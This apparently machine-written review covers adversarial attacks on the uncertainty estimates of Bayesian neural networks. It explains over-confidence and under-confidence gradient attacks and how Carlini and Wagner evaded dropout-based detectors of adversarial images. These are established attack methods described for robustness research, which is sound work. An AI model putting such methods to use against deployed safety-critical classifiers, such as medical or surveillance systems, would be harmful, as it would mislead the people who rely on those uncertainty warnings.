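# Attacks on the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian neural networks

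## Uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks and how an attacker can reach it

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. An ordinary neural network has one fixed value for each weight. A BNN gives a prediction, such as the class of an image, and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the first half of the 1990s, and much of the interest in it today comes from the uncertainty estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that people may not question a classifier that is 95% confident in a wrong class, whereas high uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in before anyone acts on the answer.

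Researchers have known for more than a decade that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. A similar change can shift the network's uncertainty estimate, with or without changing the label. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes two settings where this would matter. A doctor may use uncertainty to decide which computer-drawn tumour outlines to check, so an attacker who raises it creates needless work. Police may monitor a crowd with a system that counts people. If the light is bad and the count is too low, their only warning is high uncertainty, which an attacker could suppress.

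### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training looks for the single setting of the weights that best fits the training data. Usually many settings fit about equally well, and they can give quite different answers on inputs unlike anything in the data. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ chosen before training, and updates it on the data $D$ by Bayes' rule:

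$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The result is the posterior. A weight setting scores highly there if it was plausible beforehand and makes the training data likely. To classify a new input $x$, the BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

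A computer calculates the sum on the right. It draws $M$ weight samples from the posterior, runs the input through the network once with each, and averages the resulting class probabilities. This average is the predictive distribution. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compare the full integral to an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. The tutorial *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) sorts the usual workarounds into sampling and optimisation, and both appear in the literature on attacks.

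**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** is a sampling method that simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density, steered by the gradient, and records the particle's positions. Each position is a setting of the network's weights. If the simulation runs long enough, these settings are samples from the true posterior, so researchers treat HMC as the gold standard. It also requires an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 of Google's specialised processors, and they note that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

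**Mean-field variational inference** replaces sampling with optimisation. It gives every weight its own bell curve, independent of the others, and adjusts the centres and widths until the whole collection lies as close as possible to the posterior. In the version by Blundell and colleagues, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(D \mid w)\big]$$

where $q$ is the collection of bell curves and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The left-hand term penalises straying from the prior, and the right-hand term rewards fitting the data. The method only doubles the number of parameters. Its weakness is that $q$ tends to settle around one cluster of good weight settings and miss the rest, which makes the uncertainty too small.

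**Function-space variational inference** is motivated by the fact that users care about a network's outputs and have few opinions about its weights. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a linear approximation around its average weights, then measures the distance to the prior on the outputs at sampled sets of inputs. This lets a designer choose a prior that favours high uncertainty away from the training data, a preference that is hard to express weight by weight.

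**Monte Carlo dropout** takes the least computation of the group. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training this way is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. If the user leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input several times, each run acts as a weight sample. As with the mean-field method, these samples tend to come from one neighbourhood of weight settings and to underestimate uncertainty far from the data.

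A **deep ensemble** is a set of ordinary networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Some researchers dispute whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian, but they do well in practice. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles' predictive distributions were closer to those of HMC than standard variational inference's were.

These differences affect what we can conclude from a successful attack. If an attack succeeds against dropout, the cause could be a crude approximation, and a better posterior might have resisted it. That explanation is much less plausible when the same attack succeeds against HMC, which is a good reason to run HMC on small networks despite the computation it requires.

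### Where the uncertainty comes from

The usual measure of uncertainty for a classifier is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

The entropy of the predictive distribution is the *total uncertainty*. It can be high for two quite different reasons, and Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, showed how to separate them in BNNs:

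$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\text{the remainder}}_{\text{model}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction made with the $i$-th weight sample. *Data uncertainty* is the average entropy of these predictions. Many papers call it aleatoric uncertainty, though some use that name for the total uncertainty. *Model uncertainty*, also called epistemic uncertainty, is the total minus the data uncertainty. It measures how much the predictions from different weight samples disagree, and it is the mutual information between the label and the weights.

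Suppose three weight samples give one of two classes the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The individual entropies are 0.325, 0.693 and 0.325 nats, and their average, 0.448, is the data uncertainty. The remaining 0.245 nats are model uncertainty. If all three samples instead give 0.5, the average prediction and the total uncertainty are the same, but all of it is data uncertainty.

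| Predictions of the three samples | Average | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) uses the example of a model of coin flips, which belongs in the middle row. The best possible prediction for a fair coin is a 50% chance of heads, and more data won't improve it. In the top row, by contrast, the training data leave open which weights are right, and more data of the relevant kind would normally bring the samples together.

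The two kinds of uncertainty separate less cleanly in practice than in the formula. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale et al., 2022) questions both the measures and the idea that the two parts should add up. One known problem is that mutual information, the measure of model uncertainty, can stay low when the samples disagree but each is uncertain. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one sample gives a class a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. The samples favour different classes, but the mutual information is only about 0.02 nats out of a total of 0.693.

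Uncertainty can also be measured by variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of each class label in the same way, with the variance of the samples' probabilities as the model part. For sampled probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the total of 0.25 divides into 0.143 for data and 0.107 for model. Smith and Gal showed that the model part is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. Lowering one will therefore often lower the other, so the choice of measure may matter less to an attacker than to a statistician.

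They also noted that neither part can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. An attacker who drives the total towards zero therefore drives the model uncertainty towards zero too, as in the bottom row of the table, without having to target it separately.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that the link is even tighter when the number of samples is limited. For example, with three samples, two classes and a total uncertainty of 0.146 nats, at least 0.108 nats must be data uncertainty for any network, which leaves at most 0.038 for model uncertainty. They proved where this limit lies for two classes and conjecture where it lies for more. Model uncertainty can therefore hardly serve as an independent warning when total uncertainty is low.

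### Refusing to answer

The simplest use of an uncertainty estimate is selective prediction. The system answers when the uncertainty is at or below a threshold $\tau$ and rejects the input otherwise:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the most probable class} & \text{if } H\big(p(y \mid x, D)\big) \le \tau \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rejected input might go to a human expert or a slower test, or it might be discarded. The threshold is a practical choice, and lowering it means the model gives fewer answers, though they may be more accurate.

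Researchers evaluate the uncertainty estimate across all rejection thresholds rather than choosing one. They sort the test inputs by uncertainty, reject the most uncertain 1%, then 2% and so on, and plot the accuracy on the remaining inputs. The area under this selective accuracy curve is the average selective accuracy (ASA).

If a network classifies eight of ten images correctly and its two errors have the highest uncertainty, rejecting the two most uncertain images raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. An attacker could lower the uncertainty of the two misclassified images until they are the most certain of the ten, without changing any label. Rejecting two images would then discard two correct answers and reduce accuracy on the rest to 75%. Accuracy would fall to 60% after five rejections and to zero after eight. Plotted against the number of rejections, accuracy starts at 80% in both cases.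 A flat curve would mean that the uncertainty is no better than a random reason to reject. A falling curve is worse, because a user who rejects more images to be cautious gets less accurate answers.

Even without an attacker, the filter misses some unfamiliar inputs. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) show a dropout network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then tested on pictures of clothing. Clothing is an out-of-distribution input here, meaning a kind absent from training, so the uncertainty should be high. It is very low for some garments, while some ordinary digits get high values. The effect of an attack has to be measured against the errors the network already makes without one.

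### Following the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong, although it still looks like the original to a person. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Most of the image experiments use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which lets the attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most $\epsilon$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) uses a budget of 0.3 for the black-and-white digits of MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Both values are standard.

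An attack also depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model and its parameters. For a BNN, this includes the posterior, from which the attacker can draw any number of weight samples. Few attackers of a deployed product would have this much access. Researchers assume it anyway to test the defence in the worst case, because they don't consider a model robust if it holds up only while its details are secret.

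White-box access gives the attacker gradients. Training uses backpropagation to work out how the error changes with each weight. The same calculation shows how the error changes with each pixel, and a pixel is something an attacker can alter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\bar{p}(x), y)\big)$$

Here $\bar{p}(x)$ is the predictive distribution for input $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the loss, normally $-\ln \bar{p}_y(x)$, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

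The formula averages the predictions of the BNN's weight samples before computing the loss, because the user sees that average. Feng and colleagues warn that averaging the samples' separate gradients instead usually gives a weaker attack. A few samples are enough for the estimate, and Feng and colleagues drew ten at each step in their experiments.

One large step can overshoot, since the gradient at the original image says little about the landscape further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

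$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\bar{p}(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

"Proj" stands for projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, a pixel that starts at 0.50 might go to 0.54 and then 0.58. The next step would take it to 0.62, so the projection returns it to 0.60. PGD typically runs for forty steps. It is nearly always a stronger attack than FGSM, so testing a defence only against FGSM is a weak test.

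Nothing in this procedure depends on the loss being about labels. It needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the input, and entropy does. Ledda and colleagues write the attack on an uncertainty measure $U$ as a search for the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that minimises $\gamma\, U(x + \delta)$, with $\gamma$ equal to 1 or −1. In PGD form this becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(x_t - \gamma\,\alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} U(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

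Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives an over-confidence attack, which lowers the reported uncertainty, and $\gamma = -1$ gives an under-confidence attack, which raises it. $U$ can be the total uncertainty, the model part of it, or the variance. The formula no longer contains the correct label $y$, so the attacker no longer needs to know what the picture shows.

Success is harder to define when an attack targets uncertainty instead of the predicted label. We can check whether a label is correct, but we cannot tell from one image how uncertain the model should have been. Ledda and colleagues therefore judge success across many inputs. A good uncertainty measure is high where errors are likely, and an attack succeeds to the extent that it weakens that association.

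### Four outcomes and one number

Once a system has a rejection threshold, each prediction falls into one of four cells.

| | Sure (below the threshold) | Unsure (above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The user gets a correct answer | The system rejects a correct answer |
| **Wrong** | The user gets an error | The system rejects an error |

The standard measure of resistance to attack is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly (the top row) after an attack within the budget. Each input that moves from the top row to the bottom lowers robust accuracy by the same amount, whichever column it lands in, even though the column determines whether the error harms the user.

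An attack on the label can end in either column, and robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Suppose PGD starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and with confidence. As the probability of the correct class falls, the entropy rises, and it is high around the point where the label flips. If the attack runs out of budget there, the image ends up in the cell for rejected errors, and selective prediction has worked. If the attack can continue, the probability of the wrong class keeps rising, the entropy falls again, and the image reaches the cell for errors that go through.

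Accuracy does not change when an attack alters only the uncertainty of a network's predictions. Suppose a network classifies 100 images. 84 predictions are correct with low uncertainty, 6 are correct with high uncertainty, 2 are wrong with low uncertainty, and 8 are wrong with high uncertainty, so accuracy is 90%. A system that answers only when uncertainty is below a threshold gives 86 answers, of which 2 are wrong (2.3%). If an over-confidence attack pushes the 8 rejected errors below the threshold, the system gives 94 answers, of which 10 are wrong (10.6%). If the attacker instead raises the uncertainty of the 84 correct answers above the threshold, the system gives only 2 answers, both wrong. Accuracy remains 90% under either attack.

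Out-of-distribution inputs are the extreme case. A digit classifier has no correct class for a picture of a shoe, so the picture is in the bottom row both before and after the attack. Accuracy on it is always zero, and an attacker can change only whether the system rejects it.

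## Dropout uncertainty as an alarm for adversarial images

In 2017 several groups proposed using a BNN's uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. If an attack that changes the predicted label also raises the uncertainty, the system can reject the attacked image as it would any other uncertain input. Most of the work used dropout, because any network trained with it can provide an uncertainty estimate.

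A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit is a point in a 784-dimensional space, where nearly every other point looks like static. Many researchers think that the recognisable images form a thin, curved surface in this space, called the data manifold. Moving along the surface changes an image in a meaningful way, for instance by closing the loops of a 3 to make an 8. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change the image's meaning, so it presumably pushes the image off the surface, where no training images constrain the network's predictions. Weight samples that produce similar predictions for ordinary digits should therefore produce different ones for the attacked image, which raises the model uncertainty.

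Later evidence on whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold is mixed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and that examples which stay on it exist but are much harder to find. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used artificial data whose manifold is exactly a sphere, and found errors with a version of PGD that returns the point to the sphere after every step. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks that stayed on an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it. Nobody knows the true manifold of natural images, which may account for some of the disagreement. Even if most adversarial examples leave the manifold, an attacker can search for ones that stay on it.

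### The first detector and its first failure

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector from two measurements. One is a density estimate, which checks whether the network's internal representation of an image lies close to those of training images from the predicted class. It should catch images that land far from that class. The other is dropout variance, for images that land close to the wrong class and so look normal to the density estimate. They ran each image through the network $T = 50$ times with dropout on and computed

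$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat{y}_i^{\top}\hat{y}_i - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big)^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{y}_i\Big)$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the list of class probabilities from run $i$. This is the variance of each class probability, added up over the classes. It is zero when all fifty runs give the same answer.

They tried several attacks besides FGSM. The basic iterative method (BIM) is closely related to PGD. JSMA changes a few pixels by a lot, and C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses optimisation to find a small change that produces a wrong label. The table gives the share of attacked images whose uncertainty was higher than that of the original image.

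| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The detector that combined both measurements reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on photographs of house numbers. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

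On CIFAR-10, continuing the attack past the first error left only 4% of images with higher uncertainty than before (third row of the table). The attack kept raising the probability of a wrong class until the dropout samples agreed on it, though it was not designed to evade an alarm. A system that relied on uncertainty alone would have accepted most of the attacked images more readily than the originals. The combined detector still had an AUC of 95.4% on these images, presumably because the density estimate had fallen for 98.8% of them.

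Two months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors, including both halves of this one. They rebuilt the dropout alarm with thirty runs per image and flagged any image with a variance above 0.02. On MNIST it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary images. Ledda and colleagues later misreported this as a CIFAR-10 result and wrongly described the detector as rejecting images below the threshold. The 96% comes from Carlini and Wagner's test, since the detector's inventors gave AUCs instead of results at a fixed threshold.

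The alarm also held up fairly well against the stronger C&W attack, as long as the attack ignored it. It caught 75% of those examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then assumed an attacker who knows about the alarm, and their first attempt was the obvious one. They put the variance into the attack's objective by adding an imaginary class, "adversarial", with the score

$$\big(1 + U(x) - \tau\big)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i$$

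where $Z(x)_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ before conversion to a probability, and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. Whenever the variance exceeds the threshold, this score beats that of every real class. An attacker who makes the desired wrong class win should therefore get past the alarm too. It didn't work, and the alarm still caught 60% of the images. The variance depends on probabilities, while the rest of the objective uses raw scores. Probabilities barely change once they are close to 0 or 1, so gradient descent had little to follow, and no single weighting balanced the parts of the objective.

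The attack that worked had no uncertainty term at all. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and added up the ordinary attack losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

Each term is lowest when copy $j$ scores the attacker's chosen class above every other class by a set margin. If every copy does this, fresh dropout samples will very likely do the same, so their predictions agree and the variance is small. Attacking the average prediction is usually the better way to change a BNN's label, but here the attacker needs the individual samples to be wrong in the same way, and minimizing the sum directly encourages this. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

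Evading the dropout alarm required larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner measured their size in the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. On MNIST, the average size rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. The attack didn't require access to the exact network. On MNIST, 90% of the examples made for one network also fooled another trained on different data, and increasing the average size to 4.23 raised this to 98%.

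Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, and called randomisation the most promising direction for future work. The density estimate did worse. On CIFAR-10 it gave 80% of adversarial examples a higher density than the originals, even when the attacker was not trying to fool it. Some later authors took the relative success of the dropout alarm as a recommendation. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), for example, describes the combination of density and Bayesian uncertainty as the most robust of ten defences, although an attacker who knew which defence was in use had beaten all ten.

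### More Bayesian methods, but a weaker attack

Dropout is a crude approximation to the posterior, so it was natural to try other BNNs. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared dropout with three other approximations, including the mean-field method of Blundell and colleagues. They trained all four on MNIST and measured total uncertainty, model uncertainty and the variation ratio, which is the share of weight samples that don't predict the most common class.

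As FGSM grew stronger, accuracy fell quickly and all three uncertainty measures rose. Random noise produced a similar rise in uncertainty, though accuracy fell more slowly. Rawat and colleagues inferred that BNNs treat adversarial images as lying away from the training data, and concluded that uncertainty could be used to detect them effectively. Uncertainty also rose when they made the adversarial images on a separate, ordinary network.

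Rawat and colleagues tested only FGSM attacks, however, and Feng and colleagues later criticised the study for this. In tests by Feinman and colleagues, BIM lowered the uncertainty of most CIFAR-10 images only when it continued well past the first error, and FGSM stops after one step. The study therefore found that uncertainty rises under the attack least likely to lower it, on a dataset where many defences work that fail elsewhere. Rawat and colleagues did say that dropout still needed testing against state-of-the-art attacks.

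Their own data also contained a problem for the theory, because being far from the training data did not guarantee high uncertainty. They gave the networks images of pure noise whose pixel statistics matched those of MNIST. These images are nothing like digits, yet one of the four networks, trained with probabilistic backpropagation, was very confident about them.

### Cats, dogs and model uncertainty

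Smith and Gal addressed two gaps in earlier studies, which had used various measures of uncertainty without much argument for any of them and had mostly tested on small images.

Smith and Gal argued that an alarm should use model uncertainty rather than total uncertainty. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, so an alarm based on total uncertainty would reject it even though nobody has attacked it. To test this, they blended pairs of digits in two ways. Blending pixel by pixel gives two faint digits on top of each other, which resembles nothing in the training data. The other method used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Blending those numbers gives ambiguous shapes that still look handwritten. Total uncertainty was high for both kinds of blend, but model uncertainty rose clearly only for the pixel blends.

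The same tools exposed a weakness in dropout. Smith and Gal compressed each MNIST image to two numbers, which let them map the network's uncertainty. The map had holes, which were regions far from the training data where the network was confident even though the images were nonsense. The network confidently classified one of these shapeless images as a 2. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting weights filled some of the holes. Smith and Gal suggested that attacks on dropout networks might succeed by finding such regions, but they left developing new attacks based on this idea to future work.

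The main test used photographs of cats and dogs. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network trained on a large collection of photographs, with its last layer replaced by a dropout layer and a new output layer. Each image went through the network twenty times. The older layers had no dropout, so the weight samples differed only at the top of the network. The detector had to separate attacked photographs from a group of clean photographs and ones with random noise. The table shows the AUC for an attack budget of 5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

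| Attack | Total uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| BIM | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| BIM with momentum | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Under BIM, total uncertainty was far worse than guessing at identifying the attacked photograph, because it was lower for the attacked photograph than for the harmless one in about 93% of comparisons. Model uncertainty was still higher for the attacked photograph in about 73% of them.

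The two figures can both hold, though they look contradictory, as a small example shows. Suppose three weight samples all give a harmless photograph a 0.6 chance of being a cat. The total uncertainty is 0.673 nats and the model uncertainty is zero. For an attacked photograph, the samples give 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80. The total falls to 0.295 nats, but 0.043 of it is model uncertainty, because the samples disagree slightly. An alarm based on model uncertainty has to detect this small disagreement. Smith and Gal noted that attacks on the label tend to reduce the total, which limits how large the model uncertainty can be.

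They did not consider dropout alone a convincing defence, and reported that attacks could still succeed with changes too small to see. But they took the results as evidence that better inference would make networks harder to fool. No attack in the experiment was designed to lower model uncertainty.

### What went wrong in the code

Feng and colleagues went back to Smith and Gal's published code and found errors that made the detector look better than it was.

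The first involved batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using a mean and a standard deviation. During training, the layer calculates these from the current batch of images. Afterwards it should use fixed values saved from training, so that the result for one image doesn't depend on which others are in the batch. Smith and Gal's code left the whole network in training mode. This mistake is easy to make because dropout has to stay on, and the same software setting controls both kinds of layer.

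The code also processed the clean, noisy and attacked photographs in separate batches. Each batch therefore had its own statistics, which could affect the uncertainty of every image in it. Feng and colleagues think the detector may have separated the groups partly because of these statistics. A deployed system could not rely on this effect, since attacked images do not arrive in separate batches.

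The second error was in the code that made the noisy photographs. Pixel values were on a scale of 0 to 255, but after adding the noise the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This destroyed most of the content and made the photographs look very much alike. The network gave them very low model uncertainty, so the detector accepted them, and this counted as correct because the noisy photographs were classed as harmless.

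To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that half of the harmless photographs are noisy, and that the detector ranks every attacked photograph above the noisy ones but cannot tell attacked photographs from clean ones. Its AUC would be the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75, slightly more than the 0.728 that Smith and Gal reported for BIM. Feng and colleagues did find that the network accepted the noisy photographs while rejecting clean and attacked ones alike, and that correcting only the batch normalisation made this effect stronger.

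The code also applied softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, twice during the attack, which made the attack weaker.

After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a budget of 10/255 and plotted selective accuracy. With the original ten-step attack, the curve was roughly flat, so the alarm did no better than rejecting images at random. Under stronger attacks the curve fell, because the alarm rejected more clean photographs than attacked ones. Model uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty.

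The gradients shrank during a forty-step attack, which can make a network look more robust than it is. The paper's strongest attack, PGD+, avoids this problem by first attacking the network with dropout off. It then turns dropout back on and takes forty steps to lower the uncertainty. PGD+ reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the alarm.

Feng and colleagues did not publish a corrected AUC to replace the 0.728, and we can't tell how much each error contributed to that figure. The flat curve still undermines the original claim, because it comes from an attack that isn't designed to lower the uncertainty.

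### Testing an alarm against someone who knows about it

Researchers still report rising uncertainty as a sign that an alarm would work. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) gives an example image whose uncertainty rose from 0.222 before an attack to 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 under FGSM with growing budgets. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports a sharp rise in dropout uncertainty in a face classifier under attack, and calls this a reliable signal for flagging unusual inputs in deployment. These results show how uncertainty changes when the attacker cares only about the label. A real attacker can discover or guess that there is an alarm and choose an attack accordingly. The 96% and the 98% in Carlini and Wagner's experiments are for the same kind of alarm, and the main difference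 is whether the attack took the alarm into account.

Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a detector also try to break it. The tester defines a smooth objective that is lowest when an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, then minimises it with a strong iterative attack. Carlini and Wagner also ask for the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, since a detector that rejects many ordinary images is of little use. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) comes closer to this standard than the landmine study, because it tests defences for BNNs against PGD+ and against an attack that raises the total uncertainty.

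A failed attack is good evidence for a defence only once the tester understands why it failed, even if the attack was designed to evade that defence. In Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade the alarm, it caught 60% of their attacks because the attack's objective was badly behaved. With a different objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

There is also a mathematical reason to be suspicious of very good detection results. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a system accepts clean images and classifies them correctly. Whenever an attacker moves one of them by up to $\epsilon$, the system either raises the alarm or still gives the right class. To classify an image that an attacker has moved by at most $\epsilon/2$, we can search everything within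 $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the system accepts. The search must succeed, because the clean original is in range. Any accepted image it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the system must assign it the original's correct class.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but it can be used to check whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that anyone had built. A much more likely explanation is that the attacks in those tests were too weak.

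## The claim that posterior averaging blocks attacks on accuracy

A system needs to detect attacks only if they can fool the network. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that a good enough BNN would resist many attacks unaided, because the gradients an attacker follows cancel out when averaged over the posterior. They proved this for an idealised case and supported it with experiments. Under PGD, their HMC network classified 97.0% of MNIST digits correctly, and a network trained with variational inference classified 93.8% correctly. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute the experiments. When they re-ran the test in 2024 with corrected code and a larger budget, the figures were 2.19% and 0.07%.

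### Why the gradients cancel

A corner pixel is black in every MNIST training image because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it never affect a training prediction. In an ordinary network these weights stay near their random starting values, and an attacker can exploit them by brightening the pixel. In a BNN their posterior is the same as their prior, which is symmetric around zero. Brightening the pixel raises the loss for some weight samples and lowers it for others, and the average gradient is zero.

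The theorem generalises this to every direction that leads off the data manifold. For almost every input $x$ on the manifold,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

The proof requires unlimited training data, a network large enough to represent any function it uses, and training that has fully converged. It also requires weight samples from the true posterior, under a prior that doesn't favour one good solution over another.

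Under these conditions every weight sample fits the data perfectly, so the loss is constant along the manifold and any remaining gradient is perpendicular to it. Carbone and colleagues showed that for each sample with gradient $v$ there is another weight setting that makes the same predictions on the manifold and has gradient $-v$. Both fit the data equally well, so they should have the same posterior probability, and their gradients should cancel in the posterior average.

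That last step also requires the two groups to have the same total probability, which doesn't follow from every weight setting having an opposite. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier paper's cancellation as a conjecture and proves it for infinitely wide networks. These networks are equivalent to Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and have convenient formulas for the posterior. The average prediction for $x$ is a weighted sum of similarities between $x$ and the training images, and these similarities depend on the dot products of $x$ with those images. A small step at right angles to all the training images leaves the dot products unchanged, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction.

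The proof requires the manifold to be a linear subspace (a flat sheet through the origin), but the manifold of real images is presumably curved. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect the result to hold approximately, because the prediction at a point often depends mainly on nearby training data, and a curved surface is nearly flat close up. In their two-dimensional test, where the data lay on a straight line, the average gradient off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC networks with 512 hidden units, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network of the same size.

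Where the theorem holds, an attacker who starts on the manifold has no average gradient to follow, but adversarial examples can still exist. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in a finite network a tiny gradient with the right sign works as well as a large one. They had no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the limit.

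### Does the theorem cover uncertainty?

Both papers are about accuracy, but the symmetry behind the result also affects uncertainty. If the corner pixel could be negative as well as positive, flipping the sign of all its weights would have the same effect on the network's output as changing the pixel from $+t$ to $-t$. The posterior gives both sets of weights the same probability, so every uncertainty measure must have the same value at $+t$ and $-t$, and its slope at zero is therefore zero. The argument works for any direction off a flat manifold, provided the network is fully connected and its input weights have independent, identical Gaussian priors.

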